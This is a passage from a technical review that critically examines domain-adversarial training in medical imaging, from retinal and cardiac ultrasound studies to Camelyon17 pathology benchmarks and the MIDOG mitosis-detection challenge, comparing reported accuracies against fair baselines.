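Of the six networks, the one adapted from Topcon to Leica did best on its own target but worst on scans from the new device, the Heidelberg. Both networks with Topcon labels did clearly worse on the Heidelberg scans than the other four, whose AUCs are too close to rank. The network trained on labelled Copernicus scans and unlabelled Topcon scans reached an AUC of 0.976, while the one trained on labelled Topcon scans and unlabelled Copernicus scans reached 0.871. Both were trained on images from the same two devices, so the difference probably comes from which set had the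 labels. The Topcon patients were older, and only the two Leicester collections included off-centre scans, which can look like arrested development. Labels from Leicester may have given the network more information about the condition.

These results are good evidence that four of the networks work on a fourth make of scanner. However, the team did not run an unadapted network on the Heidelberg scans, so the results don't show that adaptation is the reason. A plain network trained with Copernicus labels might have done just as well. The paper also reports only AUC for this set, although the original problem was many false positives at a fixed threshold. With 55 normal scans, any estimate of the false-positive rate would have been rough.

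Seven clinicians with one to ten years of experience also graded the test scans, without seeing any other clinical information. The best network had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.999 for a senior grader and 0.933 for a junior one. Most of the experienced clinicians fell inside the network's 95% confidence band, and the least experienced fell outside it. The network therefore performed about as well as an experienced grader when judged against expert gradings. This result is useful for a clinic without a specialist, but it does not show whether adaptation was necessary.

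The study's disease rates favoured the method because they differed by only 4 to 13 percentage points between any two of the three development devices, so matching the features did not force many errors. If the network were used to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom had the condition, then at the reported sensitivity and specificity it would find 98 of the 100 cases but also flag about 1,080 healthy people. Only one flagged person in twelve would have the condition. If the unlabelled target scans also came from this screening population, their disease rate would be about 60 points below that of the Leicester scans, and matching the features exactly would conflict with correct diagnosis.

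### Photographs of premature babies' eyes

A study with much larger differences between its sources got a worse result. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *VEA-net*, trained a network on retinal photographs to assess retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the eyes of babies born early. The network had to recognise "plus disease" (swollen and twisted vessels), stage the disease, and recommend treatment, a return visit or neither. The data came from 737 babies in three public collections from Iran, the Czech Republic and China.

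The full network used two methods of hiding the source. One was a domain classifier with a reversal layer and three outputs, one per collection. The other was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of features that training can reduce directly, without an adversary. The team also trained versions with only one of the methods and with neither, which isolates the effect of the adversarial part. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each baby's images appear in the test set once. The table gives the average AUCs:

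| Version | Plus disease | Stage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial only | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.603 |
| MMD only | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.604 |
| Both | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.668 |

The adversarial part alone lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 on all three tasks, and accuracy also fell on all three. Chen and colleagues describe both methods as effective individually and their combination as the best, but the version with no adaptation is almost level with the combination on the first two tasks and ahead on the third. The differences are about as large as the variation between folds, so the harm is not certain, but there is no evidence on any of the three tasks that gradient reversal helped. The treatment figures are especially noisy because only the Iranian collection, which covers 68 babies, has treatment labels.

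The different mix of disease in each collection is a likely reason. About 71% of the Czech images and 62% of the Iranian images show no retinopathy, compared with 22% of the Chinese images. Laser scars from earlier treatment appear in 32% of the Chinese images and none of the Iranian images. A network trained to remove differences between the collections also has to remove some of this information about disease and treatment. The team did not test this explanation, for example by matching features within each disease stage.

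The test babies came from the same three collections that supplied the labelled training images. As the previous section explained, hiding the source is unlikely to raise the score on such a test. The team did not hold out a whole collection to stand in for a new clinic.

### A robot that had scanned only healthy hearts

In heart ultrasound, the image depends heavily on where the operator holds the probe. Soe, Yamauchi and Iwata (2026), in *Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening*, studied scans in which a robot holds it instead. They trained a network to detect signs of a heart attack from heart-wall motion in short video clips, using 10,000 examinations from a Tokyo hospital, half of them from patients who had had a heart attack. The target domain was 150 clips that a robotic arm had recorded from 15 healthy volunteers.

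On 500 other hospital examinations, the network had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a false-positive rate of 9.4%, but its false-positive rate on the robot's clips was 34.3%. The hospital and robot images were about equally noisy and sharp, but cardiologists rated only 60% of the robot's frames as good enough for diagnosis, compared with 95% of the hospital's. The robot's probe position and angle are therefore a likely cause of the higher false-positive rate, though the team could not measure the angle in the hospital clips.

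They tried two versions of gradient reversal, both with λ at 0.1. In the first, the domain classifier compared the robot's clips with all hospital clips. In the second, it compared them only with healthy hospital clips, while the task predictor still learned from both healthy and diseased clips. The second version is a form of within-class matching, possible here because the team knew every volunteer was healthy.

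For each volunteer, they trained on the clips of 12 others, used two more to choose λ and tested on the one left out:

| | No adaptation | Matched with all hospital clips | Matched with healthy hospital clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, robot | 34.3% | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| False positives, hospital | 9.4% | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity, hospital | 94.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| AUC, hospital | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.955 |

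False positives fell for all 15 volunteers in both versions. Accuracy on hospital images dropped slightly. With the second version, the network missed 54 of 800 diseased clips instead of 48, and flagged 88 of 800 healthy ones instead of 75. The second version did better than the first on every measure, as expected from the argument for within-class matching.

The gain was uneven across the three standard views of the heart. In the two views from beside the breastbone, the adapted networks made no false positives in 95 clips. In the third, taken from the tip of the heart, the better version still wrongly flagged 16 of 55 clips, down from 22.

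However, a network that called every robot clip healthy would also have had no false positives. The target domain contains no patients with heart attacks, so nobody knows how adaptation affected sensitivity on the robot's images. Soe and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on such patients before clinical use. The risk is more than theoretical, because the better version trains the network to give every robot clip the features of a healthy hospital clip. The network could do this by correcting for the probe angle, which would be useful, or by treating signs of the robot as signs of health. The 93.3% sensitivity on hospital clips can't rule out the second possibility, since those clips have no signs of the robot.

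The way the team chose λ does not protect against this, because they picked the value with the fewest false positives on two healthy volunteers, which favours any bias towards "healthy". They also did not compare adaptation with simpler methods, such as raising the decision threshold for the robot or adding its clips to the training set labelled as healthy. Either would probably have reduced false positives, with the same uncertainty about missed heart attacks. The study therefore shows that adaptation works better than no adaptation, but not that it has to be adversarial.

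The method also seems to have hidden the domain less well than reported. In the first version, the domain classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But that version flagged 52% of hospital test clips and 14% of robot clips. With equal numbers of each, guessing the domain from the diagnosis alone would be right about 69% of the time, so the features must have contained more information about the domain than the 56% suggests.

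Matching also cannot help if the robot's view does not show the damaged part of the heart wall, because the clip then contains no sign of the damage. Soe and colleagues suggest using the robot on hospital patients, or scanning healthy volunteers by hand, to separate the effect of the device from that of the people scanned. Using the robot on patients would also provide the missing sensitivity figure if some of them had had heart attacks.

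## Lymph-node slides from an unseen hospital

Most of the eye and heart studies compared adaptation with a weak baseline or none. WILDS, a public benchmark for distribution shift, allows a stricter test because every method gets the same network, labelled images and data augmentation, and labels exist for the test hospital. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled images to the benchmark and compared DANN with plain training and five other methods that use those images.

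### The task and the five hospitals

The hospital dataset in WILDS is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists check these nodes for tumour cells that have spread from the breast. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the benchmark uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The model predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour.

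| Role | Hospitals | Labelled patches | Unlabelled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1, 2 and 3 | 302,436 | 1,799,247 |
| Tuning | 4 | 34,904 | 600,030 |
| Testing | 5 | 85,054 | 600,030 |

The labelled patches come from ten slides per hospital, on which pathologists outlined the tumour pixel by pixel. The unlabelled patches come from 90 other slides per hospital. Another 33,560 labelled patches are for measuring performance on the training hospitals. About half of the labelled patches contain tumour, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

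Hospitals 1 to 3 share one type of scanner, while hospitals 4 and 5 each use a different type, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). The labelled training patches therefore all come from one type of scanner, and the test hospital's type is new to the model. Staining also differs between the hospitals.

### Domain-adversarial training against its rivals

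Sagawa and colleagues gave each adaptation method the 600,030 unlabelled patches from hospital 5. They chose each method's settings, and when to stop training, by its accuracy on the labelled patches from hospital 4. The rivals work as follows:

- CORAL penalises differences between the two domains in the means and covariances of the features, without a domain classifier.
- Pseudo-Label uses the model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled patches and updates them with every batch.
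- FixMatch takes the predicted label from a lightly altered copy of a patch and trains on a heavily altered copy.
- Noisy Student trains a "teacher" network fully before using it to label the unlabelled patches, then trains a "student" on all the patches, and repeats.
- SwAV trains the network on the unlabelled patches first, by sorting altered copies of the same patch into the same cluster. Ordinary training on the labelled patches follows.

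The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Method | Test hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 92.3 (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 93.2 (0.5) |
| Plain training | 82.0 (7.4) | 90.6 (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 90.4 (0.9) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 91.3 (1.1) |
| Plain training, no augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | 85.8 (1.9) |
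| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 86.9 (2.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 91.3 (1.3) |

Every method uses augmentation except where noted in the table, so the fair baseline for DANN is plain training with augmentation, which scored 82.0% at the test hospital. DANN scored 13.6 points lower there and 3.7 points lower at the training hospitals. The team ran each method three to ten times, depending on the dataset. The 13.6-point gap would be 3.6 times its standard error (the typical chance variation in such a gap) with ten runs and about twice with three. DANN did no better than plain training without augmentation, although it had augmentation and 600,030 extra patches.

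A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because when the team ran their code on a standard test that trains on photographs of objects and adapts to sketches, every method except CORAL beat plain training. But DANN did not beat plain training on any of the six WILDS datasets the team tried it on. It did about as well on wildlife photographs and satellite images of land use, slightly worse on product reviews, and much worse on molecules and on estimating wealth from satellite images.

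### Two pools of patches from the same hospital

The benchmark's designers balanced the labelled patches between tumour and normal tissue, but drew the unlabelled ones at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal. Sagawa and colleagues expected the unlabelled patches to be normal in about the same proportion, though they had no labels to check this. DANN therefore had to match source patches that were half tumour with target patches that were almost all normal.

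These rates, 50% and 5%, are the same as at the referral and screening sites in the earlier example. If the features matched exactly, a model that classified every training patch correctly would also flag half of the unlabelled patches, including at least 45 of every 95 normal ones. If the test patches resemble the unlabelled patches, the model's specificity on the test set would be at most 53%, and its accuracy on a balanced test set would be at most 76%.

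Because the match is only approximate, a model can exceed this limit, and CORAL did so slightly. By this calculation, the mismatch is large enough to account for much of DANN's shortfall, and most of the extra errors would be false alarms. Sagawa and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results cannot confirm that the extra errors were mostly false alarms.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, repeated the experiment with both pools of patches from hospital 5. They matched the training features first to the 600,030 unlabelled patches, then to the 85,054 test patches with the labels hidden. Their basic method uses a distance measure instead of an adversary. A second version, JointDIP, first learns features that match within each class across the training hospitals. It then matches these and a new set of features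 jointly between the training hospitals and hospital 5. The first set stands in for the missing target labels, which makes the match less likely to pair tumour with normal tissue.

| Method | Matched to the unlabelled patches | Matched to the test patches |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 81.2 (8.2) | 88.7 (5.7) |
| JointDIP | 82.7 (5.2) | 91.9 (3.1) |

Changing the pool raised accuracy by 7.5 and 9.2 points, much more than changing the method did. This supports the explanation based on class rates but doesn't isolate their effect, because the test patches also come from different slides, and in the second column the model has trained on images of the same tissue it is scored on. Wu and colleagues did not rerun DANN, and the DANN figure in their table comes from Sagawa and colleagues.

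Their table also makes feature matching look better than it is. The plain training result they list, 70.3%, comes from a model trained without augmentation, while their matching methods used colour augmentation. Plain training with augmentation reached 82.0%, and matching to the realistic pool did not improve on that. A hospital would have to label its patches before it could build the balanced pool.

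The benchmark's data would allow a fairer version of the DANN experiment. The 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the training hospitals are a random sample of their slides, as are the unlabelled patches from hospital 5, so the domain classifier could compare those two sets while the task predictor learns from the labelled patches. Sagawa and colleagues used unlabelled patches only from hospital 5. Wu and colleagues have a version of their method that corrects for class rates, but they did not run it on Camelyon17.

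### Adapting to one new hospital and testing on another

In *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets*, Falahkheirkhah, Alvarez-Melis and Huynh (2023) avoided the mismatch by using hospital 4 as the unlabelled domain. They aligned the training hospitals with its 34,904 balanced patches, ignoring the labels, and tested on hospital 5 without training on any of its images. DANN averaged 79.6% (5.2) over four runs, 11 points more than in the WILDS experiment. Their own method, which replaces the domain classifier with an optimal-transport distance between batches of features, averaged 85.0% (1.9).

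DANN's better result could come from the balanced classes, from the team's different network, which has a layer type that normalises each image separately, or from both. Their main comparison gives no score for that network trained without alignment, but their tests of the optimal-transport weight provide a rough substitute. Accuracy was 79.9% with a weight of 0.00001, which probably left the alignment almost no influence. DANN therefore probably did about as well as plain training in this set-up, whereas it did much worse than plain training in WILDS.

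Falahkheirkhah and colleagues argue that an adversary that evaluates one image at a time focuses on the most common differences between hospitals, such as overall stain strength, and neglects rarer kinds of tissue. They mapped the test patches by visual similarity and found that DANN failed much more often than their method in one region where the training hospitals had few patches. This qualitative comparison suggests a reason for the gap between the two methods but doesn't measure how much of the gap it explains.

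### What colour augmentation had already done

Augmentation alone raised the accuracy of plain training by 11.2 points at the test hospital. It included colour jitter, which changes colours at random and, as Sagawa and colleagues note, imitates differences between staining protocols. Colour is a large part of what domain-adversarial training should teach a network to ignore, so augmentation left less for the adversary to remove. Adversarial training also could not separate the remaining stain differences from the difference in tumour share, because hiding either one makes the domain classifier less successful. Colour jitter is more selective because it changes the stain without changing the diagnosis.

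The two methods that beat plain training, SwAV and Noisy Student, both depend heavily on augmentation. FixMatch does too but reached only 71.0%, so augmentation is not sufficient. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did worse because it generates labels from the start of training, when the model is still poor, whereas Noisy Student uses labels from a teacher that has already been trained. They did not report DANN without augmentation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an adversary helps a network that has never seen altered colours.

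### Unstable runs and very few slides

DANN's standard deviation of 9.2 points means that two runs differing only in their random seed would typically end up about ten points apart. Plain training was nearly as erratic at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 7.4. At the training hospitals, its runs differed by only about a point, so a developer has little chance of using those scores to pick the runs that will do well elsewhere. SwAV and Noisy Student are more useful in practice partly because their results hardly vary, so the one model a hospital installs should perform close to the ten-run average.

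The results for different seeds also don't capture the uncertainty from testing on so few slides. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology foundation models, found that the tumour patches at each Camelyon17 hospital are concentrated in two or three of its roughly ten labelled slides. When the team assigned whole slides to training, validation and test sets, the tumour share of a set ranged from 0.1% to 83%. The 85,054 test patches therefore provide far less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. Testing on a different ten slides from hospital 5 might have changed the scores, and perhaps the order of some methods.

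Tuning on hospital 4 adds to the problem, because results there are a poor guide to results at hospital 5. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a new run of plain training reached 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at one of the two remaining hospitals and 67.3% at the other. Earlier benchmark results listed by Falahkheirkhah and colleagues include a version of CORAL that beat plain training at hospital 4 (86.2% against 84.9%) but did much worse at hospital 5 (59.5% against 70.3%). Methods with more settings have more ways to go wrong here, and DANN adds the adversarial weight and the design of the domain classifier to the usual settings.

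Deciding when to stop training is just as hard without an adversary. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, retrained DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained image network, on the three training hospitals. In three runs, the score on held-out patches from those hospitals peaked after 8, 18 and 21 passes through the data, while the score on hospital 5 peaked after 1, 5 and 2.

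The average loss at hospital 5 was 2.09 with the first rule and 0.43 at the best stopping points. A model that predicts 50% for every patch has a loss of 0.69, so the longer training left the network worse than that model on this measure, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Choosing the stopping point with predicted labels for hospital 5 reduced the loss to 0.82. The early peak in target accuracy seen with DANN on handwritten digits is thus not unique to adversarial training.

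### Hospital identity in pathology foundation models

Other methods have beaten every result in the WILDS comparison. Falahkheirkhah and colleagues list 93.3% at hospital 5 for MBDG, which trains on synthetic images, and 96.5% for a vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained with Freeze-Embed. Neither method uses a domain classifier. Much recent work starts from pathology foundation models, which were trained on other slides, so its results are not directly comparable with the original table. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026), which uses features from the foundation model Phikon on this split, gives the same caveat about its own figures.

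After broad pretraining, pathology models' features still contain information about which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that their features predicted the hospital more accurately than they predicted the tissue source or cancer type. When classifiers built on these features made mistakes, they tended to confuse a patch with patches of another class from the same hospital.

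A larger follow-up, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), introduced a public benchmark for this problem that includes Camelyon data. Its robustness index measures whether patches that lie closest together in the feature space share a tissue class or a hospital. An index near 1 means that patches group mainly by tissue class. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, but even combining stain standardisation with feature correction did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals.

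Some methods try to remove hospital effects without an adversary. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat, a statistical correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features and then reverses those changes. Across 48 set-ups, a score combining accuracy and robustness fell by an average of 0.63 points, with declines in 34 of them. Contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a network to give matching images similar features, did better. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised every model's average robustness index, by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains on Camelyon. The features' ability to separate tissue classes changed comparatively little.

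Gradient reversal has also had a trial on these models. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left each foundation model unchanged and trained a small extra layer on top of its features, with a disease classifier and a reversed hospital classifier. The task was to tell two types of breast cancer apart. The data were 4,029 patches from four hospitals, with 20 slides from each, all from white women aged 60 to 79. That selection, together with balancing the disease classes, was a sensible way to limit the differences between patients. Results for four of the models, with λ at 0.5:

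| Model | Hospital AUC, before | Hospital AUC, after | Disease accuracy, before | Disease accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| UNI2-H | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The altered features seem to lose hospital information without making the diagnosis worse, but Zhang does not describe training a new classifier on them to check whether any remains. For Virchow, the hospital classifier's accuracy fell to 18%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four hospitals. The figure varies a lot between test folds, but it seems more likely that the features mislead this classifier than that they contain no hospital information.

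The test slides also came from the same four hospitals as the training slides, so the unchanged disease accuracy does not show how the model would perform at a fifth hospital. The patches were easy to classify too, because Zhang kept only those that another foundation model had classified correctly with high confidence. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that the same approach maintains or improves disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training domains.

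Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models*, used gradient reversal while training small networks to reproduce the features of three foundation models. They first trained a separate network to recognise which of 40 sites a patch came from, then froze it and penalised the small networks when their features resembled that network's. On SLN-Breast (130 slides), this added about 1.2 points of balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), averaged over eight small networks. The test set had only 26 slides, so one slide changes ordinary accuracy by about four points.

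The team again trained and tested the classifiers within one collection, and did not measure how much site information the small networks kept. Training with the published formula may even lead the networks to keep some. The formula places the reversal after the layer that translates a small network's features for comparison, so the translated features score best when they point in exactly the opposite direction to the site network's features. A small network can fully achieve that only if its own features still encode the site.

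## Counting dividing cells across slide scanners

The hospitals in Camelyon17 differ in stain, scanner and tumour share, so it is hard to say why DANN did badly there. A series of public challenges on counting dividing cells comes closer to isolating the effect of the scanner. In the first round, every slide came from one laboratory and the organisers assigned patients to scanners at random. The domains should therefore differ little in staining or in how common dividing cells are, which is close to ideal for a method that trains features not to reveal the domain.

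### The task

A mitotic figure is a cell that was dividing when the laboratory preserved the tissue. Pathologists look for the part of a tumour where these cells seem densest and count them in an area of about 2 mm². A high count usually means a fast-growing tumour, so pathologists use the count to help grade breast cancer and many other tumours. The grade helps doctors choose a treatment.

Dying cells, inflammatory cells and unusually dark nuclei can all look like mitotic figures, and experts often disagree about which cells are dividing. In *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species*, Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023) scored two pathologists against labels made with the help of an antibody that marks dividing cells. The pathologists' F1 scores were 0.736 and 0.700, so a detector with an F1 of about 0.75 performs about as well as an expert.

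Laboratories vary in how much dye they use, how long they leave it on and how thickly they cut the tissue. According to *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022), a scanner's light source, its sensor and the maker's colour calibration change the colours, while its lens changes the depth of field. A detector needs both colour and fine structure to recognise a mitotic figure, so correcting the colours cannot fully undo a change of scanner.

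### Three remedies on the same breast cancer slides

The first comparison came from Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images*. They used a public collection of 73 breast cancer cases from three laboratories. They trained a small network on eight cases from the first laboratory, then tested it on 12 more cases from that laboratory and 50 from the other two. Training included no images from those two laboratories, so testing on them measured domain generalisation.

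The team tried three remedies, alone and in every combination. Colour augmentation multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and shifted it by up to 10 units, a fairly mild change on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Stain normalisation estimated the colours of the two dyes in each image and recoloured the image to match a fixed reference. Domain-adversarial training treated each of the eight training slides as its own domain.

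The domain classifier took features from two depths of the network. To keep training stable, the team alternated between phases with and without the adversarial signal and reset the domain classifier's parameters at the start of every cycle. Each new classifier had to learn from scratch to detect whatever slide information remained in the features, much as a leakage probe does.

The table gives the mean F1 of three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

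| Training | Same laboratory | Two other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.08) |
| Colour augmentation | 0.61 (0.01) | 0.58 (0.03) |
| Stain normalisation | 0.57 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.02) |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.61 (0.02) | 0.55 (0.05) |
| Colour augmentation + stain normalisation | 0.55 (0.01) | 0.48 (0.08) |
| Colour augmentation + domain-adversarial | 0.62 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.00) |
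| Stain normalisation + domain-adversarial | 0.61 (0.01) | 0.51 (0.02) |
| All three | 0.57 (0.01) | 0.53 (0.03) |

Without colour augmentation, domain-adversarial training raised F1 at the new laboratories from 0.33 to 0.55. Colour augmentation alone did slightly better, at 0.58, and adding the adversary to it raised F1 to 0.62. This last gain is the fair measure of what the adversary added. It is promising but based on three runs, and stronger colour augmentation might also have closed some of the gap.

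It is surprising that the adversary helped, because the eight training slides came from one laboratory and one scanner. The network learned to suppress differences between those slides, and this also helped on slides from other laboratories, which looked different in other ways. Part of the gain may come from ordinary regularisation.

Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images* (2019), with a redesigned network and a fourth remedy, stain augmentation, which randomly varies the estimated amount of each dye. They raised the adversarial weight steadily from 0 to 1 between the 5,000th and 10,000th training steps. Colour augmentation with domain-adversarial training again had the highest F1 at the new laboratories, 0.609 (0.017). Adding the adversary improved every other method there except stain augmentation, though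 those scores appear only in a plot. At the training laboratory, the adversary did not improve results, and colour augmentation alone had the highest F1, 0.62.

The same paper's second task was to outline cell nuclei in organs absent from the training data. The best combination was stain normalisation with domain-adversarial training, at 0.851 (0.011), but the test set had only six images. Adding the adversary to either kind of augmentation made the results worse, so the best method to combine with it differed between the two tasks.

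Lafarge and colleagues also note that their domain classifier used areas of only 24 by 24 pixels, while the mitosis classifier used 64 by 64. The smaller area is enough to recognise a stain. With a larger one, the domain classifier might detect differences in the cells themselves, and training against it could remove features that the mitosis classifier needs.

### A second team, the same slides and a different winner

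Otálora, Atzori and colleagues (2019), in *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same split of the same breast cancer slides, but asked the network to classify patches cut out in advance instead of searching whole images. They added a prostate task, telling Gleason pattern 3 from the more aggressive pattern 4. The prostate training patches came from six centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and the outside test set came from Zurich. They trained four networks for each version and report these averages, as F1 / AUC:

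| Training | Mitosis, same laboratory | Mitosis, other laboratories | Prostate, same collection | Prostate, Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.48 / 0.64 |
| Colour augmentation | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.67 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.68 |
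| Colour augmentation + stain normalisation | 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Colour augmentation + domain-adversarial | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| All three | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.67 |

Domain-adversarial training on its own was clearly best by both measures on mitoses from the other laboratories. It raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.91, so it improved the ranking of patches as well as the fit of the threshold. But the AUC at the training laboratory fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and Otálora and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

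The F1 scores on the outside mitosis set need careful interpretation, because 469 of its 974 patches (48%) are mitoses, compared with about 4% at the training laboratory. Labelling every outside patch a mitosis would give an F1 of 0.65. Three of the seven versions scored below that, and all three used stain normalisation.

Adding colour augmentation to domain-adversarial training raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.62 in Lafarge's 2017 study but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.67 in Otálora's. On the prostate slides from Zurich, the seven AUCs lie between 0.64 and 0.69, with standard deviations of up to 0.06, so their ranking means little.

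The team chose the learning rates using test-set results, but they did so with the plain networks, which should favour the baseline, if anything. They describe a domain classifier that recognises the centre, but all the mitosis training patches came from one centre, so the domains there were presumably individual slides, as in Lafarge's work. On the outside mitosis set, the difference between domain-adversarial training and colour augmentation was statistically significant in two of four runs.

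### The 2021 challenge and its reference detector

The MIDOG challenge (MItosis DOmain Generalization) tested methods on slides that the entrants never saw. The organisers collected 300 breast cancer cases from one Utrecht hospital and randomly assigned 200 to training and 100 to testing. The ranking was based on 80 of the test cases, and teams used the other 20 to check that their software ran.

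Four scanners each digitised 50 training cases. Only the cases from the Leica GT450 had no labels, so that teams could try unsupervised adaptation. The test cases came from the GT450, one of the other training scanners (a Hamamatsu XR) and two scanners that were not used for the training cases.

The organisers entered their own domain-adversarial detector as a reference, outside the competition. They built it by attaching a reversal layer and one domain classifier to the end of the feature extractor in RetinaNet, a standard network for finding objects in images (Wilm, Marzahl and colleagues, 2021, *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm*). Every batch had three patches from each of the four scanners, including the unlabelled one. The adversarial weight rose from 0 to 1 on the schedule proposed by Ganin and Lempitsky.

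Wilm and colleagues trained the detector three times and chose the version to keep by its performance on held-out training slides and by a high domain loss, which they took as a sign that the features contained little information about the scanner. They compared it with two versions trained without an adversary. One used no normalisation or augmentation, and the other used normalised images and the same augmentation as the adversarial detector (flips, small distortions, and changes in brightness and contrast).

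| Scanner | Role in training | Mitotic figures | Plain, no augmentation | Plain, augmented | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | Labelled | 203 | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| Leica GT450 | Unlabelled | 197 | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Pannoramic 1000 | New | 99 | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.734 |
| Hamamatsu RS | New | 124 | 0.562 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| All four | | 623 | 0.628 | 0.698 | 0.718 |

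The numbers of mitotic figures are calculated from the precision (the share of detections that are right) and sensitivity that the paper reports. The last two columns differ only slightly. By the same calculation, the reference found 450 mitotic figures with 180 false alarms over all four scanners, and the augmented plain detector found 436 with 190.

Most of that difference comes from the Pannoramic 1000. On this scanner, the reference found 80 of 99 mitotic figures with 39 false alarms, while the augmented plain detector found 74 with 56 false alarms. But the detector without augmentation had only 35 false alarms there, so the reference partly reversed an increase in false alarms caused by augmentation or normalisation. On the other new scanner, the two augmented detectors found the same number of mitotic figures.

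Adversarial training did not help on the GT450 either, although this was the only test scanner for which it had extra unlabelled images. Half of the training patches were centred near a known mitotic figure, which could not be done for the GT450 because its images had no labels. So the GT450 patches probably had fewer mitotic figures than the rest, a mild form of the mismatch that seems to have hurt DANN on Camelyon17.

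With gradient reversal, images from different scanners overlapped more in maps of the features. Wilm and colleagues did not train a leakage probe, so it is unclear how much scanner information remained. The plain detector trained with augmentation still grouped the GT450 images separately but found mitotic figures in them just as well, so hiding that scanner was not necessary.

This comparison isolates the effect of gradient reversal reasonably well, because the network and training scheme stayed the same. Its main weakness is that the paper gives one score per method and no spread between training runs. The overall gain was 0.020. The organisers' report gives overlapping 95% intervals of 0.665 to 0.762 for the reference and 0.639 to 0.745 for the augmented plain detector. These intervals reflect only the choice of test slides.

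### What the better entries did

Four of the seventeen teams beat the reference. The winner had an F1 of 0.748, with an interval of 0.704 to 0.781, which overlaps heavily with the reference's. The table's scores for the two new scanners are approximate. They are midpoints of the confidence intervals that Aubreville and colleagues report, because some of the scores they print by scanner fall outside their own intervals. Wilm and colleagues also scored two of the detectors by scanner, and the midpoints are within 0.02 of their figures on both new scanners.

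| Detector | Defence against scanner differences | F1, all scanners | Pannoramic 1000 | Hamamatsu RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical (winner) | Swapping colour information between training images | 0.748 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| TIA Centre | Stain normalisation | 0.747 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Tribvn Healthcare | Synthetic images in other scanners' styles | 0.736 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| CGV | Synthetic images in other scanners' styles | 0.724 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
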